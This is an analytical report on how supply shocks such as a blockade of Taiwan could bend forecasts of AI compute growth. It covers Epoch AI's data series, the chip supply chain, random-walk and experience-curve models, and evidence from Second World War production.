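# Geopolitical shocks and the growth of AI compute

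## Compute trends and the supply chain behind them

Compute is the computing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People measure it in arithmetic operations or in standard chips. The amount used to train leading AI models has multiplied every year for more than a decade, and much of the improvement in the models has come from that growth. Many forecasters of AI progress therefore start by measuring how fast compute grew in the past, then extend the trend to estimate how much AI developers will have in, say, 2030. In doing so, they assume that whatever caused the past growth will continue to sustain the trend.

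In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) extrapolated the growth of AI supercomputers, meaning large clusters of AI chips (processors specialised for AI work) on a single campus. They collected data on about 500 of them and found that the performance of the leading ones grew by a factor of 2.5 each year between 2019 and 2025. In March 2025 the largest was Colossus, which belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI. It had 200,000 chips and about $7 billion of hardware, and drew some 300 megawatts. If the trend holds, the leading cluster of June 2030 will have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues considered whether chips, money or power would prevent this, and expected power to be the main constraint. Two million chips looked attainable to them, given how fast chip production had grown.

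Most of those chips would come from factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war or blockade there could stop deliveries, however smooth the trend had been. A forecaster can ignore this possibility, state that the forecast assumes it won't happen, or assign it a probability. The sensible choice depends on how likely such events are and how much they would change the series. Export controls, pandemics and energy crises are also potential shocks, meaning events outside the forecaster's model that move a series away from its trend.

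### The four series

Forecasters mostly extrapolate four data series. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, publishes most of the current figures. It writes on its dashboard *Trends in AI*, last updated on 5 November 2026, that the trends "appear set to continue through 2030".

| Series | What it measures | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance | Operations per second that one dollar of AI chips buys | 1.49 times since 2023 (Epoch AI, November 2026) | 1.7 years |
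| Installed stock | All AI compute in existence | 3.3 times since 2022 (Epoch AI, January 2026) | 7 months |
| Largest cluster | Performance of the leading AI supercomputers | 2.5 times, 2019–2025 (Pilz and colleagues) | 9 months |
| Training compute | Operations that go into training frontier language models | 5 times since 2020 (Epoch AI, November 2026) | 5.2 months |

Price-performance grows most slowly, and its growth is uneven. Epoch AI measures it by dividing the total performance of the AI chips customers bought each quarter, from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, by what they paid. It grew by an average of 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36 to 66 per cent. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled annually as spending moved to Blackwell, a new generation of chips from the US company Nvidia. Because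 the average is based on only twelve quarterly points and spans a large product change, it is a poor guide to growth in any single year.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses data going back to the mid-2000s and finds a broadly similar rate. Performance at 16-bit precision, a number format common in AI training, doubled every 1.43 years, while release prices doubled about every five years. Together, these imply that performance per dollar doubles roughly every two years. This is a useful check because the figures in the table share much of their raw data, and three of the four people who wrote *Trends in AI Supercomputers* worked at Epoch AI.

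The installed stock is the compute accumulated from past production. In January 2026 it stood at more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The production flow is the compute that manufacturers make and deliver in a given period. Epoch AI estimates that the quarterly flow grew at a rate of roughly six times a year in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 set off a rush for chips, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

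If the flow grows by a factor *g* every year, the stock eventually grows by the same factor, and a share of 1 − 1/*g* of the stock is less than a year old. With *g* at 2.5, that share is 60 per cent. The average of 3.3 in the table includes the rush of 2023, so more recent growth should be slower. Epoch AI reported in *Data Insights* on 18 November 2026 that compute capacity had grown 2.6 times in a year.

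For the largest clusters, the factor of 2.5 combines two yearly increases of about 1.6 times, one in the number of chips and the other in the speed of each chip. The number of chips depends on what factories can deliver to one buyer, and their speed depends on the arrival of new generations, so a shock could interrupt either without the other. More recent data show faster growth. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for the largest single data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. By November the record holder was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The two measures differ somewhat because Pilz and colleagues fitted their line to 57 systems that had ranked among the world's top ten, while the newer figure follows only the record.

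Training compute is growing fastest, at four to six times a year (Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval). It can grow faster than the stock of chips because developers also train for longer and the leading ones have taken a growing share of the world's compute. That share cannot keep growing indefinitely. Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that most AI compute was still outside the top laboratories, but that their share could become much larger within a few years, after which their growth would depend more directly on total chip production. While a laboratory holds a small part of the stock, it can respond to a cut in chip production by renting or buying a larger part, so training compute may keep rising for a time.

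### From design to data centre

The United States dominates the design of AI chips, the first step in making them. According to Epoch AI's January 2026 figures, Nvidia's chips provide over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute, and Google's and Amazon's chips provide much of the rest. All three companies outsource manufacturing.

Factories need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to make the most advanced chips. These machines use light of very short wavelength to pattern transistors, and the Dutch company ASML is their only commercial supplier. The factories also need materials such as gallium and germanium. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026), Chinese companies supply almost all of both, and Chinese germanium exports to Taiwan fell to zero between 2022 and 2024.

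The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, on what the industry calls 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* credits TSMC with the "vast majority" of world capacity at 3 nanometres. The more familiar claim is that Taiwan makes over 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. The Stimson Center gives a figure of about 90 per cent for the most advanced logic chips, without a reference. An earlier version of the figure comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (2021), in which the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, gave Taiwan 92 per cent of capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres and South Korea the other 8. Those data were for 2019, before TSMC had either a 3-nanometre process in volume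 production or a working plant in Arizona. Around nine tenths seems a reasonable estimate of Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic in 2026, but the evidence does not support a claim as exact as "over 90 per cent".

A fast processor is of little use if it has to wait for data. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory dies next to the processor, solves this problem. Three companies make almost all of it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States. Taiwan is not the leading producer of this memory, but the memory must be joined to a logic die before an AI chip can use it.

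Advanced packaging joins the logic die to the memory stacks. In TSMC's version, chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS), they sit side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, as Epoch AI explains, so a shortage of CoWoS capacity can hold up production even when both components are available.

In 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory by value, but only about 12 per cent of advanced logic production, according to Epoch AI. Most of the remaining logic goes into phones and ordinary computers. AI companies could therefore outbid other customers in a mild shortage of logic wafers. In a shortage of packaging or high-bandwidth memory, they would have few other customers to outbid, so AI chip output would fall roughly in proportion.

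Many of the firms that build finished chips into servers are also Taiwanese. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from September 2026, reports that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin platform relies on 150 supply-chain partners in Taiwan. AMD's competing Helios system relies on Taiwanese firms for both packaging (Advanced Semiconductor Engineering and Siliconware) and servers (Wiwynn, Wistron and Inventec). The number of partners doesn't show their market share, and some of these firms may be easy to replace, but protecting the chip factories alone would not secure the supply of AI systems.

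The geography of the supply chain reverses only at the last step, the data centre and its electricity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates from customs data that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered by manufacturers since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. A blockade of Taiwan would therefore leave most of the existing stock untouched but would affect later additions.

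### The plants in Arizona

The factories that TSMC is building outside Phoenix have so far reduced dependence on Taiwan only slightly. In May 2026, one of the six planned plants was operating, with a high proportion of usable chips according to the Stimson Center, and it had produced wafers for Nvidia's AI chips. But Jacobs reports in *Washington tells Silicon Valley the Taiwan chip risk is no longer theoretical* that TSMC had to send the first such wafer back to Taiwan for advanced packaging. As long as that remains the normal route, wafers from Arizona add little security, and the share of AI chips that pass through Taiwan is higher than the share of logic dies made there.

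Official targets for moving chip production to the United States are ambitious and hard to compare. The Trump administration wants domestic plants to meet 40 per cent of US demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Its commerce secretary has also spoken of moving 40 per cent of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States, a much larger shift that Taiwan's government has called impossible. Jacobs estimates, more modestly, that projects already under way would raise US capacity for all types of chip by roughly half by 2030, to about 10 per cent of world output. It would therefore be unwise for a forecast to 2030 to count on Arizona as a substitute for Taiwan.

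### How a shock can hide in the data

A serious interruption may not be obvious in the four series. When supply falls, a manufacturer with regular customers may well keep its list price and let the waiting time grow. Customers who cannot wait pay resellers the higher street price. A series that uses list prices therefore does not change, despite the shortage.

Epoch AI acknowledges that its price-performance series is open to this problem. The series uses one representative purchase price per chip and leaves out later price cuts and spot prices. The combined line for the H100 and the closely related H200 is the exception, and its price falls from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Relative to an H100 at its 2025 price, for example, the performance per dollar of the GB200, a Blackwell chip, rises from 1.72 at the end of 2024 to 1.76 a year later. The whole gain comes from the adjustment for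 inflation, because neither the chip nor its assumed price changed. The series would have shown the same improvement even if buyers had been paying resellers 30 per cent extra throughout.

Changes in the mix of chips can also mislead forecasters who track only price-performance, because average performance per dollar can rise while supply falls. The H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export controls, offers about a third of the H100's performance per dollar. If a ban had removed it from the market in the first quarter of 2025 and nothing had replaced it, the total performance that customers bought would have fallen by 2 per cent on Epoch AI's figures, while average performance per dollar would have risen by about 9 per cent.

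The stock and flow estimates have other weaknesses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips once they are ready for delivery or installation, so it includes those sitting in warehouses for lack of electricity. When the underlying figures cover six months or a year, Epoch AI spreads the sales evenly across the quarters, which would hide a stoppage of a few weeks. It estimates Nvidia's sales largely from reported revenue. If a shortage pushed prices above the assumed ones, it would overestimate the number of chips sold, although Nvidia's occasional disclosures of shipments provide some check. Most of the estimates have 90 per cent intervals that span a factor of about two.

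Even a change that reaches the data can be hard to identify. The production flow shows hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant. They may only reflect a lull between product generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026. A moderate shock in the same months would have looked much the same. The production flow is still the best series for detecting a shock, because it is closest to the factories and doesn't include a large stock of older chips that would dilute the loss.

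### Shocks and ordinary scarcity

Long queues and rising prices can come from a supply disruption or from growing demand. A shortage is exogenous if its cause lies outside the growth of AI, such as an earthquake, a blockade or a government ban. It is demand-driven if factories are producing as much as before, or more, but customers want still more. Prices can look the same in both cases, but output falls below its trend in an exogenous shortage and usually keeps growing in a demand-driven one.

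Demand has kept AI hardware in short supply for years. Logic wafers, packaging and high-bandwidth memory have all been scarce since 2023, and packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. AI demand also drove the memory shortage of 2026. Memory makers have switched production lines to high-bandwidth memory for AI, which leaves less capacity for the ordinary memory in phones and computers, so the shortage has spread well beyond AI. Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52 to 63 per cent of chip designers' spending on AI chip components between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, while packaging fell from 19 to 15 per cent. Higher prices and more memory per chip would both raise memory's share, so it is not an exact measure of the shortage, but in either case the demand came from AI. That demand does not seem to be easing. In May 2026, Luke Emberson and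 Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimated that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write, was growing much faster than the capacity to process them.

The production flow grew by a factor of 2.5 a year while all three components were scarce, so the trend already includes the drag from bottlenecks of the usual size. A forecaster who extends that trend and then subtracts something for the memory shortage counts the same drag twice, unless the shortage is markedly worse than the earlier ones. Subtracting something for a blockade would not count any drag twice, because no year in the series contains one.

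The two kinds of shortage interact. An industry that sells everything it makes has no idle production lines and little inventory, so an exogenous loss of a given size hurts more than it would in a slack market. Both kinds are present in 2026. AI demand had already made memory scarce when the war in Iran halted Qatar's production of helium, which chip factories need. A forecaster cannot tell from the price of memory alone how much of the shortage is due to AI demand and how much to the loss of helium.

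## What a supply shock does to a growth series

Growth series deviate from their trends even in quiet years. To judge how much a blockade would add to these deviations, a forecaster first needs to know how large they normally are and how quickly uncertainty grows over longer forecasts. Researchers have worked this out for the falling costs of technologies such as transistors and solar panels, and the same mathematics applies to the growth of AI compute.

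### The random walk with drift

Many technologies get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. On a logarithmic scale that makes a straight line, so forecasters work with the logarithm of the cost, written *y*. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use the model

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*)

Here *μ*, the drift, is the average yearly change, and *n*(*t*) is random noise with mean zero and standard deviation *K*. With *K* at 0.25, the series typically ends a year roughly a quarter above or below where the drift alone would have put it.

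Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. Each step starts from wherever the last one ended, so the series makes up for a bad year only by chance. An older approach fits a straight line to the whole record and treats every departure from it as temporary. A forecaster who fits a line therefore assumes that the series will recover fully from a shock, while one who uses a random walk assumes no recovery. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short horizons.

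Suppose the forecaster has *m* yearly changes, takes their average as the drift, and extends it for *τ* years. The forecast can go wrong because of noise in the future and because of noise in the past:

- Each future year adds independent noise with variance *K*², so *τ* years add *τK*².
- The average of *m* past changes has variance *K*²/*m*. The forecast multiplies that average by *τ*, which multiplies the variance by *τ*² and gives *τ*²*K*²/*m*.

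Past and future noise are independent, so the variances add up:

variance of the forecast error = *K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

When *K* is 0.25 and the drift is estimated from five yearly changes, a four-year forecast has a standard deviation of 0.67 in logarithms, or a factor of about two in either direction. With forty yearly changes, the factor would be 1.7. For a ten-year forecast from five changes, it is nearly four, and two thirds of the variance comes from uncertainty in the estimated drift.

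The formula takes *K* as known, but a forecaster usually has to estimate it from the same few years of data. When Farmer and Lafond measure errors in units of the estimated noise, the expected squared error rises by a factor of (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3), where *m* is the number of yearly changes. The expected squared error doubles with five changes and is infinite with three, about the length of Epoch AI's price-performance series. Other technologies are a better source for *K*. Over nearly four decades, it was 0.24 for transistors and 0.38 for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. Faster-improving technologies also tended to be noisier, and on Farmer and Lafond's fitted line, a technology improving as fast as AI chips would have a *K* of about 0.3.

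### How well the formula fits

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by hindcasting. They chose a past date, forecast later costs from the previous five yearly changes in cost, and compared the forecast with what happened. They did this nearly 6,400 times for 53 technologies, from chemicals and beer to hard disks, with horizons of up to 20 years.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice as large, apparently mainly because bad years cluster. When Farmer and Lafond let 63 per cent of each year's random disturbance carry over into the next, the predictions matched the errors at almost every horizon. However, they chose 63 per cent because it gave the best match. Direct estimates for individual technologies averaged only about 25 per cent, which their tests rejected as too low. The correction is useful, but nobody has confirmed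 it independently.

The sample also makes trend forecasts look more accurate than they are. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. Someone choosing technologies in advance would not have known which ones to drop. Even for the technologies they kept, progress tended to be slower than predicted when forecasts extended beyond about eleven years, although few of the series were long enough to test this.

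These series all record costs, while most compute forecasts extrapolate quantities. Farmer and Lafond thought, based on exploratory work, that production was more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. For example, the growth of wind power changed abruptly around 1988, and a 1980 forecast of nuclear power based on its past growth would have been far too optimistic. The formula therefore probably gives too narrow a range for the installed stock of AI compute, even without a war.

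### Adding rare jumps

The noise in the random walk comes from a bell curve. With *K* at 0.25, a fall to a fifth of the trend within one year would be more than six standard deviations from the average, so the model treats it as practically impossible. A simple remedy is to add a rare jump:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + *μ* + *n*(*t*) − *J b*(*t*)

*b*(*t*) is 1 in a year with a shock, when the series drops by *J*, and 0 in all other years. The annual hazard, *h*, is the probability of a shock in a given year. For simplicity, *h* is assumed to be the same every year, and shocks can recur. Over *τ* years, the jump term lowers the average outcome by *hτJ* and adds *h*(1 − *h*)*τJ*² to the variance.

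The change in the average and the variance understates what happens to the worst outcomes. Take the four-year forecast from five yearly changes, and add a 2 per cent annual hazard of a shock that cuts the series to a fifth. These numbers are only for illustration. The median outcome falls by about 7 per cent, but the probability of a very bad outcome rises many times over:

| Outcome after four years | No jumps | With jumps | Bell curve with the same mean and variance |
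|---|---|---|---|
| Below a tenth of trend | 0.03% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
| Below a fifth of trend | 0.8% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Above five times trend | 0.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |

The last column shows the forecast from allowing for shocks with a wider, slightly lower error band. This forecast still understates the chance of the worst outcomes, and it doubles the chance of a very large boom, even though a blockade would not make a boom more likely.

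Farmer and Lafond tested the effect of large surprises by simulating random walks whose noise had fatter tails than a bell curve. The fatter tails increased the errors mostly at short horizons, whereas the real errors were too large at long horizons as well, so they concluded that fat tails were not the main reason for the poor fit. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary surprises in technology costs, but it has little bearing on a blockade. Their simulated surprises were as likely to be good as bad, and they judged the result by the average squared error, which can hide a rare disaster.

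### Why a short series cannot reveal the hazard

Epoch AI estimates the installed stock from sales since 2022, leaving out older Nvidia chips because they make up so little of the total. These data cover about four years, and no shock stopped most production in that time.

Four years without a shock are weak evidence that shocks are rare. If the probability of a shock is 1 per cent a year, the chance of seeing none in four years is 96 per cent. If it is 10 per cent a year, the chance is still 66 per cent. Four years without a shock are therefore only about 1.5 times as likely at the lower probability, and a standard test at the 5 per cent level could rule out only annual probabilities above 53 per cent. Forty years without a shock would lower that limit to about 7 per cent. Switching to quarterly or monthly figures would not help, because they would add data points but cover the same four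 years.

A forecaster can still calculate a hazard from a series without shocks, but the answer will come mostly from the starting assumptions and won't reflect conditions in Taiwan. Laplace's rule of succession treats every probability as equally likely before the data come in. After four years without a shock, it gives a hazard of one in six. The Jeffreys prior, another common starting point, gives one in ten.

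The series gives even less information about *J*, the size of the drop, because it contains no drop to measure. The value of *K* estimated from it holds only for calm years. A forecast that takes its error band from such a series is in effect conditional on no large shock occurring, whether or not the forecaster says so.

Pooling data from many technologies, as Farmer and Lafond did, works well for ordinary noise but less well for wars, because a major war affects many industries at once. Fifty technologies observed over the same twenty peaceful years therefore provide much closer to twenty years of evidence about war than to a thousand. The large technology datasets also contain few collapses of any kind. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) assembled cost and production data for 62 technologies and noted that annual production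 rarely fell significantly in any of them.

### Pulse, delay and slope change

Shocks also differ in what happens afterwards. In a pulse, output falls for a time and then returns to its old path. In a delay, output resumes its growth but reaches each level later than it would have. A slope change alters the growth rate.

Delays, pulses and slope changes each have a counterpart in the random walk. A delay is a single jump down, because the series never returns to its earlier trend. For production that grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, a permanent fall to a fifth of trend is the same as a delay of about 1.8 years. A pulse is a jump down followed by an equal jump up, and a slope change is a new value of *μ*. The jump term as written therefore assumes that every shock causes a delay. This overstates the long-run damage from a brief port closure and may understate the damage from a war that slows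 the industry's growth for decades.

Solar panel prices went through something like a pulse in the 2000s, rising when materials became expensive and later resuming their long decline. AI compute has already had a slope change without any war, when production growth slowed after 2023.

### A stoppage of one year

A small example shows how much the kind of shock matters. Suppose the installed stock starts at 1 and triples every year, as Epoch AI estimates the real stock did in 2025. To stay on trend, manufacturers must produce 2 units in the first year, 6 in the second and 18 in the third.

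If production falls by 90 per cent for one year, manufacturers deliver 0.2 units instead of 2, and the stock ends the year at 1.2 instead of 3. The stock is then about 0.8 years behind trend, which is the logarithm of the ratio of trend to actual stock (3/1.2) divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor (3).

How the lag changes next depends on production in the second year. If production returns to its old path, manufacturers deliver 6 units, the stock reaches 7.2 instead of 9, and the lag shrinks to about 0.2 years. If the whole production path has slipped by a year, manufacturers deliver only the 2 units due the year before. The stock reaches 3.2, and the lag settles at one year over the following years.

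The table also includes a slope change, in which nothing stops but production only doubles each year after the first.

| Stock at the end of | Trend | Pulse | Delay | Slope change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 3 | 1.2 (0.8 years behind) | 1.2 (0.8) | 3 (0) |
| Year 2 | 9 | 7.2 (0.2) | 3.2 (0.9) | 7 (0.2) |
| Year 3 | 27 | 25.2 (0.1) | 9.2 (1.0) | 15 (0.5) |
| Year 5 | 243 | 241.2 (0.01) | 81.2 (1.0) | 63 (1.2) |

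The pulse removes 1.8 units, which is more than the initial stock but less than 1 per cent of the total by the fifth year. The delay also removes 1.8 units in the first year, then another 4 in the second and 12 in the third, because the industry always makes what it would otherwise have made a year earlier. The slope change causes little loss at first but the largest loss by the end.

When growth is fast, the lasting damage depends much more on how far future production is delayed than on how much output is lost during the stoppage. If production fell by only 50 per cent in the first year but all later production still came a year late, the stock at the end of the third year would be 10 instead of 27, about 0.9 years behind. A 90 per cent loss followed by a full return to the old path would do far less damage.

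This would not be true of a slow-growing industry. If the stock grew by 5 per cent a year, the same 90 per cent loss would leave it 0.9 years behind, and ten years after production had fully recovered it would still be more than half a year behind. Fast growth shrinks the lag because each year's output is much larger than everything made before. At 2.5 times a year, a somewhat slower rate that is closer to recent growth in AI compute, the lag shrinks only slightly less, to just under 0.3 years one year after the stoppage instead of 0.2.

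Whether a stoppage causes a pulse or a delay depends on what work continues while the factories are idle. Manufacturers can triple their output in the second year only because companies spend the first year building production lines, installing machines and designing faster chips. If ships cannot leave port but this work continues, production can return to its old path once the port reopens. If construction stops too, later growth is delayed. The delay can be longer than the stoppage if, for example, a war destroys factories that take several years to rebuild.

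### What the example leaves out

The example assumes that no chips are retired. Epoch AI estimates that a chip's typical lifespan is probably three to six years. When the stock triples every year, chips more than three years old make up less than 4 per cent of it, so retirement hardly matters while growth stays on trend. After the stoppage, they make up about 9 per cent of the smaller stock. Owners could reduce the loss by running old chips for longer, if they can repair and power them.

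It also treats the stock as a single pool, although companies can move chips from one use to another. An AI developer that holds a tenth of the stock and wants to triple its compute on schedule would need 0.3 of the 1.2 units at the end of the stoppage, or a quarter of the world's compute. It might get them by outbidding others, which would leave everyone else with 0.9 units instead of 2.7. Or it might keep its training runs on schedule by serving fewer customers. A developer that held half the stock could not triple its compute, since it would need 1.5 units, more than all the chips in existence.

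Finally, customers in the pulse are ready to pay for 6 units in the second year, just as they would have been without the shock. A war that caused a recession might make them less willing to pay, while a shortage that raised prices might attract more investment than before. We can't tell from the example which effect would be larger.

### When lost production means lost learning

The example has also assumed that chips made after the stoppage are as cheap and fast as they would have been anyway. This is what a time trend implies, because it makes cost depend only on the date. The main alternative is the experience curve, also called Wright's law, in which unit cost falls by a fixed share with each doubling of cumulative production. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. In logarithms,

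*y* = *y*₀ + *ωx*

where *x* is the logarithm of cumulative production and *ω* is a negative number. For transistors, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, estimated an *ω* of −0.85, which means that each doubling cut the cost by nearly 45 per cent.

On the experience curve, a stoppage also interrupts learning. As a rough illustration, combining the annual tripling of the stock with Epoch AI's figure of 49 per cent a year for price-performance gives an *ω* of −0.36. With cumulative production at 1.2 instead of 3, compute at the end of the first year would cost 39 per cent more than on trend. One year later, the extra cost would drop to 8 per cent after a pulse. After a delay, it would approach 49 per cent, because the technology would be a year behind.

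Higher costs can also slow the recovery. If customers spend what they had planned in the second year, but compute costs 39 per cent more, they get 4.3 units instead of 6. The stock then reaches 5.5 instead of 7.2, which puts it almost half a year behind trend rather than 0.2 years. It still catches up eventually.

Past forecasts don't settle which of the two models is right. Nagy and colleagues tested six formulas on their 62 technologies, and the experience curve did best, with the time trend close behind. Lafond and colleagues also found the experience curve slightly more accurate on 51 technologies, but they gave it the true figures for later production, an advantage no real forecaster would have.

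The experience curve and the time trend are hard to tell apart because production usually grows at a steady rate. If cumulative production grows by *r* a year and cost changes by *μ*, both in logarithms, then an experience curve with *ω* = *μ*/*r* gives exactly the same forecast as the time trend, as the economist Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. Adding up production over many years also smooths out its fluctuations. Lafond and colleagues show that the variance in the growth of cumulative production is approximately tanh(*g*/2) times the variance in the growth of production, where *g* is the logarithmic growth rate. Only about 5 per cent of the variance remains in an industry that grows by 10 per cent a year, compared with half in one that triples every year. A stoppage in AI chip production would therefore separate the two models much more clearly than most events in the historical data.

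Even a close correlation between production and cost wouldn't prove that making more chips lowers their cost. Causation may run the other way, since lower prices increase demand and therefore production. Some technologies have also improved a great deal with hardly any production. Lafond and colleagues stress that the causal relationship is not established. The Second World War is an especially interesting test because production changed for military reasons.

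The question was still open in late 2026. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, expect the time trend and the experience curve to diverge once the growth of solar power slows, as it must before solar and wind supply all the world's energy. They forecast a median solar cost in 2050 of about $8 per megawatt-hour with a time trend, and $12 to $15 with an experience curve under plausible decarbonisation scenarios. They consider that gap small compared with the overall uncertainty. A sudden stoppage would probably produce a larger gap in the short run than a gradual slowdown.

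For AI chips, the effect of a shock on learning also depends on which production counts as experience. TSMC learns from every advanced wafer it makes, and most of those go into phones and ordinary computers. An export ban that reduced only AI chip production would leave much of that learning intact, while a blockade of Taiwan would interrupt nearly all of it. Research and chip design could continue in either case, so the experience curve may overstate the lost progress even under a blockade.

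### Size and frequency

The models calculate the consequences of assumptions about shocks, but forecasters have to choose the assumptions. An annual hazard of 0.5 per cent means a 2 per cent chance of at least one shock in four years, and a hazard of 5 per cent means a 19 per cent chance. The short record of AI compute is compatible with both. Forecasters also can't use that record to estimate how much production a blockade would stop, or whether the stoppage would delay the construction of new factories by a month or by five years. They have to get these numbers from past wars and industrial accidents, from engineers who know how long a damaged factory takes to restart, and from judgments about what governments are likely to do.

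## Wars and blockades in older technology series

Wars have often cut off supplies and redirected factories, and economists have measured the effects in detail for a few industries. The Second World War is especially useful to study because production rose and fell for reasons that had little to do with cost. This makes it easier than in peacetime to separate the effect of experience from that of time.

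### American factories in the Second World War

US defence spending rose almost thirtyfold between 1940 and 1942, and the number of each weapon the government ordered depended mainly on the fighting. In *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020) treat this as a natural experiment, in which outside events change one factor much as an experimenter would. They point out that the government had twelve criteria for placing contracts in 1940, including price, but only three by March 1942: fast delivery, keeping the best factories free for the most difficult products, and using firms that needed little new machinery.

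Orders also came in waves. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month in September and cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour hours per car still fell almost continuously. If cost had depended on the current rate of production, it should have risen when output dropped.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer assembled three sets of cost records and estimated the same equation on each:

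change in log cost = *α* + *β* × change in log cumulative production

Here *α* is the time trend, the progress that would have happened however much the factory produced, and *β* is the effect of experience. Adding current output as a variable made almost no difference. In the first set of records, the labour needed per unit fell by 6.6 per cent a month. Cumulative production grew by about 20 per cent a month and *β* was −0.217, so experience accounts for 4.4 percentage points of the fall and the time trend for the remaining 2.2.

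| Records | Series | Measure of cost | Fall per month | Share due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships, aircraft and vehicles | 152 | Hours of labour per unit | 6.6% | 33% |
| Military products of all kinds | 523 | Cost per unit, early and late in the war | 0.8% | 60% |
| War Department contracts | 10, of which 7 in the estimate | Price index | 0.8% | 54% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) concludes, as did an earlier version of the paper, that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally to falling costs. The even split is an average over quite different results. Products also varied widely, and contract prices for common goods such as clothing rose during the war.

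The contract data are the weakest of the three. When Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer give each branch of the War Department its own time trend, the effect of experience disappears, although the margin of error is so wide that the original estimate could still be right. The results also depend on how much each factory had made before the war, which nobody recorded product by product. For aircraft, they assume that prewar production was a fifth of wartime production, because US industry had built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it. Under other plausible assumptions, the time trend's share can rise to about 70 per cent.

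The most serious limitation of the wartime evidence for AI chips is that wartime factories mostly made fixed designs. Boeing froze the basic design of its B-17 bomber after building 134 of nearly 7,000, and depots elsewhere made most of the later changes. Nvidia replaces its designs every year or two, so much of the improvement in AI chips comes from research and design, which the wartime records barely cover. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer also could not find monthly research spending for each product, so some of what they attribute to experience may be the result of research.

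Still, the study gives a better starting point than assuming that all progress comes from production. If experience accounted for all the improvement in the price-performance of AI chips, losing 90 per cent of one year's production would leave compute 39 per cent more expensive than its trend at the end of that year. If experience accounts for half the improvement and research continues during the stoppage, compute would be 18 per cent more expensive. Using the range of shares in the table, the increase would be 14 to 25 per cent.

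A stoppage might also erase some of the gains from production experience. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer tested this by letting part of past experience lose its value each month in their equation, which then fitted the data hardly any better. This is mildly reassuring about short interruptions. But most wartime production lines were busy until their orders ran out, so the records contain little evidence about restarting a factory after a year idle.

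### Why productivity could fall in the same war

Alexander Field, an economic historian at Santa Clara University, argues that the Second World War held American manufacturing back. In *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War* (2022), he estimates that total factor productivity in manufacturing, the output produced from a given amount of labour and capital, fell during the war and was still lower in 1948 than in 1941.

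He blames the speed of the change, because manufacturers had to switch abruptly to goods they had never made and then switch back in 1945. Shortages of materials also left workers and machines idle. Japan's conquests in South-East Asia in early 1942 cut off about nine tenths of the natural rubber the United States used, while German submarines sank tankers carrying oil up the east coast. Manufacturers had learned a great deal about building bombers and cargo ships, but few customers wanted either after 1945.

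Field's result is compatible with falling costs for nearly every weapon. Suppose a car factory needs 1,000 hours for each of its first tanks and 500 a year later. A productivity series for tanks starts when the changeover is most disruptive, so it shows a doubling. It leaves out the cars the same workers would have made with methods they had refined for years. An aggregate measure includes that loss, but it requires a price for every tank, and wartime prices were negotiated with a single buyer. Field's comparison of 1941 with 1948 partly avoids this problem because manufacturers made mostly civilian goods in both years.

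The same could happen in a crash programme to replace Taiwanese chips. The cost per chip might fall steeply at new factories in the United States while the world had far less compute than it would have had in peacetime. A forecaster who tracked only those factories' costs would miss most of the shortfall.

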